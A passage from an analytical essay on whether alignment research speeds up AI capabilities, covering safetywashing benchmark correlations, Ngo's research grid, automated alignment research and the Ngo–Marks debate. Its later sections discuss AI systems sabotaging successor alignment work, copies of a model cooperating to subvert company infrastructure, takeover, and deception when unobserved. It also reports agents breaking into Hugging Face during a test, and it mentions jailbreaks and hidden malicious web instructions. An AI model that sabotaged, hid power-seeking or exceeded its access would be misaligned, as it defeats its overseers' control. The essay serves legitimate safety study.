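where ΔS is the gain in the safety score, ΔC is the gain in general ability, and k is the gain in safety that usually comes with one point of general ability. Suppose k is 0.5. A method that adds 6 points of accuracy and 3 points of anomaly detection has a differential gain of zero. If it adds the 3 points of detection without any accuracy, the gain is 3. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 5 of detection scores 4, the best of these results, but the more cautious rule would still favour the one that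 left accuracy alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika also spoke loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, which can't be a literal ratio, because a method with no effect on capabilities would require dividing by zero.

Some of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples of large externalities are techniques developed for other reasons. Pretraining, for instance, makes models more accurate but also improves several measures of robustness. Other examples are projects with safety goals. Training a model on users' preferences across many tasks tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cited the InstructGPT paper as an example. They suggested instead teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (asserting only what the model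 holds to be true). Because accuracy is a general capability, they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

This proposal is much milder than Soares's request. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't ask capabilities researchers to stop, and they thought humanity would eventually need more capable AI. They wanted safety and capabilities researchers to work together, as security engineers do with other software engineers. Some people said they had to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that there were already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that safety researchers could also wait for others to produce the necessary capabilities and then use them. That is good advice for most researchers, but it works only if the companies that build stronger models let outsiders study them.

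### A questionnaire for safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed the x-risk sheet, a list of 15 questions that researchers answer about their own papers. The first eight cover how the work might reduce existential risk and whether it is likely to last. The next six cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In one, researchers describe a way the work could hasten general capabilities. In another, they tick a box if the work helps research on any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, planning, following clear instructions and helpfulness. The last question is for any other comments.

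Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several existing papers, including one on adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures that an attacker has altered in the most damaging way. This makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it greatly increases the cost of training. The method therefore has no obvious capabilities externality, but these drawbacks also give companies good reasons not to use it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the sheet that most don't. This is a problem for their proposal, because a safety method that makes a product worse or more expensive is less likely to speed up AI, but companies are also less likely to adopt it and make their products safer.

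Another sheet was for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers had labelled actions as good or bad to test whether an AI agent behaved morally as it played. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet describes this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box about general goals is unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups.

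That may well be true, but it is the familiar argument that someone else would have done it anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, so they were judging their own work. The sheet is useful because it makes researchers consider side effects they might otherwise ignore. However, they fill it in with arguments and ticks rather than the two measurements, so a researcher who wants a favourable answer can usually find one.

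### Safetywashing

Two years later, a team led from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety examined the benchmarks that researchers use to claim progress on safety, rather than single methods. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many of these benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. A company can do this for publicity, and an academic to win a grant. Some work also counts as safety research only because a safety team produced it, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper.

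They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. This sum, the first principal component, captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the formula is

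capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for five invented models, with two tests of general ability and two of safety:

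| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.0 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 1.0 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 1.5 | 80 | 60 |

When there are only two tests and they correlate positively, the first principal component gives each the same weight, 1/√2. Model E's maths result is 1.41 standard deviations above average and its reading result is 0.71 above, so its capability score is 2.12/√2, or 1.5. The models rank the same by truthfulness as by capability, except that C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the differences in rank are 3, 0, 3, 2 and 2, so Σd² is 26 and ρ is −30 per cent. A company could raise its truthfulness score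 just by training a stronger model, but that wouldn't raise its score for resisting jailbreaks.

Among the real benchmarks, the correlations with capability included these:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Solving language problems that fooled older models | 81.5% |
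| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
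| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The safety benchmarks' correlations with training compute were mostly similar. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user preference, was about as closely tied to the capability score as MATH, one of the 12 tests that define the score.

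The results were hard to guess from a description of the benchmark. Some people had argued that resisting attacks is a separate skill from intelligence, and others that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for them. The first view was roughly right about jailbreaks and the second about ANLI. AdvGLUE adds typos, changed words and other attacks to an ordinary language test, but its correlation with capability was 65.5 per cent, slightly higher than the 61.7 per cent for the ordinary version.

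The way a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. When models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, the correlation was 32.8 per cent if judges scored only truthfulness, and 72.9 per cent if answers also had to be informative. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment, but it needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative.

Calibration is an even clearer case. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

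Brier score = (calibration error)² + remaining uncertainty

A model can have a better Brier score than another even if it is less well calibrated. For example, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 95 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is 15 percentage points, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to its remaining uncertainty of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Its Brier score is therefore 0.07, far better than the first model's. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for calibration error alone.

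Hendrycks had the idea for the study, made the main decisions about how to present it, and had helped create many of the benchmarks, so he had an interest in the results. But his own ETHICS benchmark turned out to measure mostly capability, even though he had recommended work on human values as a way to avoid externalities. MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which he also helped create, had favourable results.

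Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability and try to keep it low. They also advised safety researchers to leave problems that scale will solve to the people who are scaling up models anyway, and to work on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. They called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research in machine learning, because intuitive arguments had been such a poor guide to the correlations. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They listed arguments on both sides of most topics and showed that plausible ones could be wrong, but they didn't ask any theorists to predict the results.

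### What the correlations can't settle

The figures are fairly rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true one from about 0 to 70 per cent. Eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so there were fewer than 26 independent cases. All 26 had publicly available weights and dated from the spring of 2024 or earlier, before companies began releasing models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The correlations may differ for those newer models, and Ren and colleagues recommended checking them again as training methods change.

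A larger problem is that a correlation across models doesn't show what any particular method does. Every chat model in the study had already been fine-tuned to behave as an assistant. The remaining differences between them came largely from size and pretraining, so it isn't surprising that users' preferences followed capability, and this shows little about what the fine-tuning had achieved. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, so their preference didn't follow general ability in that case. But Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models, so fine-tuning doesn't always outweigh size.

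The same problem affects their criticism of scalable oversight. They classed GPQA and QuALITY as tests of scalable oversight, found that both track capability, and concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving capabilities. But an oversight researcher can use a hard science question to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that does. The experiment's important result is how much the method helps that person judge the model's answers. The model's own GPQA score is only a condition of the experiment, so its correlation with capability provides almost no information about the method.

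Researchers can avoid this confusion by keeping the model fixed and testing it before and after they apply a method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. Ren and colleagues agreed that this works in principle but doubted that people would keep to it. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes unambiguous ones, whose answers are stated in the text, for comparison. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety. If a benchmark becomes popular and a bigger model improves the score, companies will report the improvement, whatever the benchmark's designers intended.

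But the result of the before-and-after test depends on which capabilities researchers measure. RLHF slightly raised InstructGPT's score on one standard test and nearly halved its score on another. On those two tests alone, RLHF would seem to have no capabilities externality, or even a negative one. Yet contractors greatly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, and the x-risk sheet counts helpfulness as a general capability, so by that definition the externality was very large. Christiano thought RLHF made AI more useful without doing much for the abilities that make it dangerous. He could accept all of these results, and the two sides would still disagree about whether usefulness is the kind of capability that matters.

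A method can also speed up AI without affecting any benchmark of capability. Suppose a company makes its assistant much better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The assistant is no better at maths or programming, but banks that had refused to use it now sign contracts, and the company spends the money on a larger training run. A defender of measurement could reply that this effect is usually smaller than the effect of direct work on capabilities, and that avoiding it would mean giving up all safety work that companies want. Both points are reasonable, but RLHF suggests that the commercial effect isn't always small.

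Ideas from alignment research can also spread to capabilities work. Anthropic's paper on induction heads described how existing models work without changing them, so testing them before and after would have shown no difference. The paper still helped inspire H3 within a year. Such tests measure the direct effect of using a method, whereas the arguments about publishing interpretability research were almost entirely about what other people might do with the results.

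Some work that correlates with capability may also be worth doing. The advice to leave such problems to scale assumes that the improvement will come before people need it and that the correlation will last. A model does better on TruthfulQA largely because it knows more, and a future model that had learned to deceive people would know the answers too. Ren and colleagues partly accepted this point, writing that if the rare failures people fear most persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

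They also acknowledged that a low correlation does not guarantee quality. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Where the correlation is strongly negative, researchers can make a model look safer by making it less capable, and the smallest models will tend to have the best scores on a test like WMDP. Such a score is informative only alongside a measure of what the model can still do.

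### Definitions by kind and by intention

Ngo thought it was a mistake to sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (Ngo 2024), published a month after the study of benchmarks, he argued that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes problems. The most important discoveries tend to be useful in many ways that nobody foresees. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all living things, and Ngo expected a breakthrough in understanding neural networks to be similarly broad.

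He gave examples from several branches of alignment research. Methods for catching a model's mistakes will also help produce better training data, and one group had already used language models to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Techniques for extracting a model's hidden knowledge might uncover knowledge about protein folding in the weights of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

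Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who expects alignment to be very difficult will consider most existing research useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic will approve of much of it. Ngo thought that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research but what he called applications research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and won't generalize far. If he is right, counts of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading, perhaps including the share of safety researchers in Christiano's estimate.

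Ngo proposed judging research by two features that people can see without predicting its consequences. The first is whether it concentrates on a model's average behaviour or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and happen mainly when the model expects not to be caught. The second is whether it aims to make something work, to describe how models behave, or to understand the thinking that produces the behaviour. He compared machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied what animals and people did and considered their mental states beyond the reach of science. Together the two features form a grid:

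| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. Ngo defined capabilities research as work near the top left of the grid and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between. He admitted the exact positions are subjective.

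A later reviewer of the post liked this approach but wanted to change the features. The reviewer preferred to ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism, because research can look inside a network and still be shallow, for instance if it finds only that changing some setting improves performance. They also preferred methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable to methods that people repair after each failure. They thought researchers should study people as well as AI, since people are often confused about what they want.

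One commenter on the post thought all this was unnecessary. They defined alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI aligned, and capabilities research as research whose main goal is to make it more capable. They hoped that people who now think about how to train an AGI would start to think about whether the AGI their colleagues build would be aligned. Ngo objected that a definition by motive would favour people who belong to the right community and express the right opinions. The commenter replied that researchers usually state their motives openly and can judge them more easily than the long-term effects of their work. They added that funders should still judge each proposal by how useful it is.

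Whether RLHF counts as alignment or capabilities research depends on the definition. If research is classified by intention, RLHF was alignment research when Christiano used it to prepare for scalable oversight, but the same training run would be capabilities research for someone who mainly wanted a more capable chatbot. If it is classified by measured effect, the answer depends on whether helpfulness counts as a capability. On Ngo's grid, RLHF is a kind of engineering, closer to scaling than to agent foundations, whoever does it.

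An interpretability result such as induction heads is fairly easy to classify on the grid, because mechanistic interpretability is near the alignment end. It is harder to classify by the researcher's intention. Ngo gave the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, who he thought had done more for alignment than almost anyone. He was sure that Olah cared about alignment but couldn't tell how much of his motive was curiosity about neural networks. Ngo also thought curiosity was a good sign, since it seems to have driven many great scientific discoveries. Another participant considered Olah's work nearly irrelevant to alignment and attributed this to his motives. They preferred interpretability researchers who start from a safety problem and work backwards.

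The theorem about cooperating programs was intended as alignment research, but its proof depends on Löb's theorem, which Löb published in 1955 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. A theorem doesn't change a model's score on any test, so by the standards of Hendrycks and Mazeika, the theorem about cooperating programs has no measurable externality or benefit. It belongs in the corner of Ngo's grid furthest from capabilities research, but that doesn't make it safe or useful. Ngo's examples of research with uses for both alignment and capabilities include agent foundations, because MIRI worried that it might advance capabilities. The commenter thought that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might even do harm, and Ngo agreed that a project's position on the grid should also depend on whether it is feasible.

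The student can apply Ngo's grid or examine her own motives before she chooses a project, but she can measure externalities only after she has run the experiment. By then she has already discovered the method, though she can still decide whether to publish it.

These definitions differ most for a company that trains a frontier model so that its safety researchers can study it. Ngo suspected that some people who scale up models at Anthropic think of their work this way. Judged by intention, this work would be alignment research. Judged by effect, it advances capabilities, and on the grid it is scaling, the standard example of capabilities research. In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds that the goal of advancing alignment more than capabilities is hard to separate from other goals, such as preventing an overhang or gaining time for later alignment work, and that this makes it easier for people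 to deceive themselves and others. A company with any of these goals could sincerely call its work alignment research while training the same models as a company that had never thought about alignment.

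## 2024 to 2026: automated alignment research and the dispute over the distinction

Critics who describe such a company usually have Anthropic in mind. Many people worried about AI risk believed that it had promised not to push the frontier by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. Its published statement was weaker, saying in 2023 that it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress. It also held back the first version of Claude for a time. Neither practice prevents a company from training the strongest model in the world.

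In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some LessWrong users felt misled because they had understood that the company would follow the frontier without advancing it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that if Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had discussed this intention publicly, his staff and the wider alignment community could have responded properly when he gave it up. Ngo added in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change. An intention that a company shares only in conversation may lead outsiders to trust it more, but is close to useless as a restraint because the company never has to announce that it has changed its mind.

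Ngo credits Anthropic for delaying Claude's release, but the delay now has critics. One commenter thought that if Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT came out, it would probably be the chatbot their grandmother uses, and politicians would take Amodei more seriously. As the commenter said, whether the delay was bad for the world depends on whether Anthropic would have used that influence better than OpenAI did.

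Anthropic's staff justify their work in several ways, which makes it harder to assess. According to Ngo, they sometimes talk about alignment and sometimes about beating OpenAI or China. He thinks they ignore, at least in public, how much Amodei's scaling work at OpenAI helped create the problem he now hopes to solve by racing at Anthropic.

### Using AI to align AI

The norm depends on the assumption that people can do alignment research without also producing more capable AI. This assumption is hardest to believe when the alignment researcher is itself an AI system. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic wrote that frontier models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether these models could help alignment researchers as much.

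Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this on an open problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. OpenAI researchers introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, and the usual measure of success is

gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

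where W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. If W is 60, C is 90 and S is 75, the method has recovered half of the gap.

Wen and colleagues had far more promising research ideas than people to work on them, so they built AI agents that proposed ideas for this problem, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers and concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

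A good solution to this problem would also interest capabilities researchers. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but training one to write a good research plan is harder because there is no answer key. A method that gets the most out of a strong model despite poor supervision would help. Ngo suspects that grading such tasks will be the next big bottleneck in capabilities. He expects most work on grading to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not good enough to supervise much stronger ones reliably.

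Anthropic's August study had a more conventional safety goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude try to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Claude proposed training methods and data for a pretrained model. It had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. It could test a method, look at the results and try again.

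Anthropic reported that Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures without making the model less capable. The best methods also improved results on safety benchmarks that Claude had not used during its research, and on Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had used in its research.

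The study also compared Claude with human researchers on deception. Claude closed 85 per cent of the safety gap, and the researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model started with a score of 60 and a perfect score were 100, closing 85 per cent of the gap would raise its score to 94, and closing 20 per cent would raise it to 68.

This is impressive, but the task suits a machine because a benchmark shows after every attempt whether the last change helped. A system that can run many experiments therefore has an advantage over a person with better judgement but less time. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would betray its developers if it were sure of success. The withheld tests make it less likely that Claude merely taught the models to pass particular benchmarks, though all of these tests measure failures that people already know how to provoke. A factor of 4.7 is also modest,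 given that GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

These methods do very well on the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, because they improved safety and left general ability about the same. But the test doesn't cover the automated researcher that found them. Its procedure would work much the same way if someone replaced the deception benchmark with a programming benchmark. A company that has built a system to search for training methods that make models more honest therefore has most of what it needs to search for methods that make them better at programming.

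### Does it matter which research speeds up more?

A simple model shows what automation would have to achieve. Let T_A be the years that alignment still needs at the current pace, and T_C the years until someone builds a dangerous system. If AI makes alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, alignment is ready in time if

T_A / a ≤ T_C / c

Suppose alignment needs six years and the dangerous system is four years away. If AI makes both alignment and capabilities research five times faster, alignment takes 1.2 years but the dangerous system arrives in 0.8. Alignment is finished in time only if its speed-up factor is at least 1.5 times that of capabilities research, however large both factors are.

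Automated research could favour either alignment or capabilities. Capabilities research may depend more on enormous training runs, which AI systems can't speed up as easily as reading papers and writing code. Alignment research may depend more on judgements that no benchmark can score. The balance also depends on how the people in charge divide their AI systems and computing power between the two.

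One commenter argued that capability gains look much less harmful to someone who expects AI systems to do perhaps 90 per cent of alignment research. On this view, work that advances capabilities more than alignment now could still do more good than harm if the resulting systems later solved alignment. Soares's argument about serial time would also be weaker, since an AI system might work through a long sequence of insights much faster than generations of mathematicians. This reasoning depends on the systems being trustworthy before alignment has been solved.

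Ngo thinks that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. People who defend such work usually say that it will have some effect in futures where the two skills differ. Ngo argues that if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, especially its conceptual side, they could easily have invented reasoning models, which have greatly advanced AI.

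An alignment researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI agreed with him, calling it a very tenuous way to do good and wishing that people working on it would stop. When someone asked whether it would even be a mistake to make models better at philosophy, the answer was that it probably would be, depending on the details. That is a much stricter rule than one against training larger models. It also rules out a model that can notice bad arguments about alignment, which many alignment researchers want.

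### Ngo's case against reasoning at the margin

Automated alignment research is the latest example in Ngo's broader argument. He claims that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. His main examples are RLHF and the early scaling of language models. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to add up consequences on that scale. He says that great power should not go to people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, a tendency he calls pessimization, or to communities that fail to hold them to account.

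Ngo blames a habit of judging work by its marginal impact, the difference one person's work makes given what everyone else is doing. This requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, and money, prestige and colleagues' approval give a researcher at an AI company reasons to guess in favour of the project.

Ngo thinks the people who could have corrected such mistakes, himself included, were too afraid of criticizing powerful people and too willing to assume good faith. While writing the essay, he discovered that he had once voted strongly against a post about the community's unwillingness to challenge AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He had also accepted Sam Altman's argument that faster progress would reduce the hardware overhang. He believed Altman was sincere until he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would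 make any overhang larger.

In the comments, Ngo gave what he called a stylized history of how the meaning of alignment research could stretch one step at a time. Some people work directly on the hard parts of alignment. Paul Christiano's work on RLHF was meant to lead to more such research, and Amodei scaled up models partly to support work like Christiano's. People then came to count all of this as alignment research, although each step depended on the one before. This account explains how a community could drift so far from the norm without anyone openly abandoning it.

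He doesn't propose a better definition. He tried for some time to save the distinction and concluded that "alignment research" had become too corrupted to use as a rallying cry. He recommends several rules of conduct instead:

- Treat arguments about marginal impact like a promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The danger in both cases is that other people are making the same calculation.
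- Choose as if deciding for many more people than yourself, since others may copy you or reason as you do.
- State publicly which beliefs an important decision depends on, and say so when they turn out to be wrong or you change your mind.
- Be willing to move away from money, prestige or power, and to criticize people who have them.

Ngo also favours research aimed at deep scientific understanding, if people of high integrity do it. Someone who followed these rules would be less likely to try to limit the damage by joining a company they considered unethical, or to race because they believed their own side was the good one. But the rules still allow discoveries that happen to make AI more capable. Ngo was happy with research on double descent, a puzzling pattern in which a network's performance gets worse and then better again as the network grows, even though he considered it much more relevant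 to capabilities than some other work he praised.

### How well do the new rules work?

One commenter argued against abstention using much the same reasoning as the advice to choose on behalf of many people, even though that advice seems to favour abstention. If everyone worried about AI risk had stayed away from AI companies 15 years ago, the commenter argued, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have made progress, but more slowly. The people building AI would then have cared less about the danger, and those warning governments would have looked like complete outsiders. Lukas Finnveden, who researches AI strategy, pointed out that the commenter was applying Ngo's own principle. Finnveden thought the principle was good but doubted that it was the source of the disagreement.

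Finnveden also thought that Ngo had left out a necessary step. Most of the people Ngo criticized believed that speeding up AI was harmful but that other effects could outweigh the harm. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefits. Ngo replied that nobody can do this reliably, and that he was objecting to how people reasoned. He pointed to arguments that always erred in the same direction, and to people who did not revise them after ChatGPT.

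Ngo then suggested that when someone justifies their work by a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the guess is very hard to check, others should assume by default that the justification is a rationalization, unless the person has already shown integrity, for instance by criticizing their own employer. Finnveden preferred a community in which people try earnestly to estimate such effects and are sometimes wrong. He expected Ngo's default to demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The default would also cast doubt on Ngo's own belief that the field would have done better with more courage, which is also hard to check.

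Another commenter noticed a tension in the rules. People who fear rationalization usually prefer standard methods that others can check, such as those of economics. Ngo wants people to rely more on integrity and on how their choices relate to other people's, and both are harder to check. Someone could also choose whichever idea of integrity suits them. According to a further reply, his criticisms had earned him plenty of respect and attention, so he may be following an incentive too.

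Someone in the thread also offered evidence against part of Ngo's account of the history. Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries at the time, because the team had realized that optimizing too hard against a reward model would fail and had measured when it did. Ngo found this surprising and said it moved him somewhat from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

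Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the alignment community with. One commenter argued that if everyone in it had refused to do capabilities research, most people at Anthropic would be working on alignment, rather than 90 per cent working on capabilities, and alignment would be further along by the time AI reached its present level. Finnveden found this plausible but thought it an odd sense of "making things worse". He thought the community had improved alignment at any given level of capability, compared with a world that had no alignment community. Both comparisons leave out calendar time. If some alignment work takes 25 years however many people help, reaching today's level of capability early is a loss even if alignment looks better at that level.

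### Marks's reply from Anthropic

The most detailed defence came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight. He agreed with Ngo that the distinction between alignment and capabilities doesn't match a real division in the science, but he drew a different lesson. He argued that researchers who study one will keep running into questions about the other, and that avoiding those questions will make their science worse, while keeping the answers secret will slow everyone else down. Marks thought many alignment researchers already made the mistake of avoiding questions that seemed to be only about capabilities.

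Marks also defended Christiano's decision to start with RLHF even though Christiano was really interested in methods such as debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had worked, they wouldn't have known whether the gain came from the debating or from the human judgements that debate shares with RLHF. By testing the simple method first, they can learn how much the complicated one adds. Marks thought that skipping such steps almost always backfires.

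Marks's other scientific objection was that Ngo relies too much on his own sense of what counts as deep progress. Marks prefers to test an insight by whether people can do something with it. He pointed out that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress, even though Ngo often praises it. Ngo answered that he mostly praises the early work on circuits and induction heads. He added that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and compared the science he wants to Darwin's fascination with birds and beetles that others found ordinary.

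Neither Ngo nor Marks defends the old rule against researching capabilities. Ngo told Marks that he doesn't want to restrict which questions people ask. They disagree about whether alignment researchers have done more good than harm, and Marks said the answer would decide whether he should change careers. He recognized his own way of choosing projects in Ngo's account of Christiano. He said that if that approach had made things worse, he should give it up, and he wouldn't argue that this time would be different.

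But he thought Ngo had hardly counted the benefits. He listed several ways in which things could be worse:

- AI systems as capable as today's could cause a great deal of havoc, and mostly don't because they refrain from it.
- They might not describe their reasoning in words that people can monitor.
- They might be excellent at making money but useless for tasks without a clear score, such as investigating how another AI system behaved.

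Marks thought many things had gone better than expected and that alignment work had probably contributed to much of this, partly by favouring language models over other routes to AGI. But in retrospect he found the arguments about overhang bad or half-baked. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better but put most of it down to luck. A fair assessment would have to separate the effects of alignment work from luck, which neither man claimed to have done.

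Marks considers the commercial effect of alignment research unavoidable, so for him it doesn't settle the matter. Another commenter thought it counted against much of the work, arguing that companies will have to fix obvious and costly faults anyway. On this view, if alignment researchers fix them early, products improve and AGI comes sooner, so the world gets no extra time to benefit from the fix. People also lose years they could have spent on problems that are harder to see and that no company has a reason to solve.

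This is a strong argument against specializing in problems that companies will solve for themselves, but one writer replied that it has a gap. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An incident like that may well persuade companies to work on the underlying problem, but it may not persuade the world to stop and wait until they have solved it. The writer concluded that early work on obvious problems still has some value, though less than one would think, and that work which makes hidden problems visible has more. The same writer thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would do more good as outside evaluators.

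Marks's career advice is closer to the old norm than his defence of Anthropic might suggest. He thinks it very unlikely that the best way to improve the world is to speed up one's preferred AI company, so he would not encourage the student with the offer to make training cheaper. He recommends independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, government institutes, and safety teams at AI companies. He also warned that alignment work on a company's products can free other staff to work on capabilities, because the company would have assigned someone to it anyway.

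### One generation aligning the next

Marks's positive case depends on using each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Suppose developers build a series of systems called AI-1, AI-2 and so on. Marks wrote that the plan works if two things are true of every system AI-N:

1. AI-N does not successfully take over.
2. AI-N is useful enough to help people ensure that both conditions hold for AI-(N+1).

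The second condition is that AI-N can do the necessary work and doesn't sabotage it. If both conditions hold for AI-1, and each system ensures they hold for the next, they hold for the whole series, much as in a proof by induction.

The first condition holds today because AI systems can't take over. Later systems might be able to, and people would then have to rely on better computer security, on safeguards around the model, or on the model not being disposed to try. Marks thinks researchers can prepare for this, because much of the work will consist of tasks that are hard to score, such as writing an accurate report on an incident. He works on scalable oversight for this reason. If the plan has any chance of success, even slightly more honest and useful models are valuable, since each one helps with the next.

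In a real series, each step has some chance of failing. If every generation has a 95 per cent chance of meeting both conditions, independently of the others, ten generations in a row succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance is 99 per cent, they succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and the true figures could be higher or lower. A trustworthy system makes it more likely that people will align its successor, while one that secretly sabotages the work could spoil all the later generations.

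Ngo objected mainly to the first condition, because people have no reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over. A company can therefore believe its plan is working until it fails. He thinks AI companies are roughly in that position already. The test he suggested instead is that an AI system should not gain more power for its own purposes than people gain by deploying it.

Ngo compared the developers to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because the people he governed were divided. Copies of one model have less to divide them than the people of India had. Anthropic tries to align Claude by giving it a strong and consistent character, and Ngo suspected that this would help copies of Claude cooperate, making their failures more extreme and harder to detect. He guessed that Anthropic either already had no compelling reason to rule out that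 Claude had subverted parts of the company's computing infrastructure, or would have none in about six months. He offered no evidence that Claude had done so.

His test is also hard to apply because it requires people to measure how much power a system has gained for itself, which a deceptive system would try to hide. But it at least directs attention to gradual changes that someone could notice before a takeover, such as people handing over more decisions.

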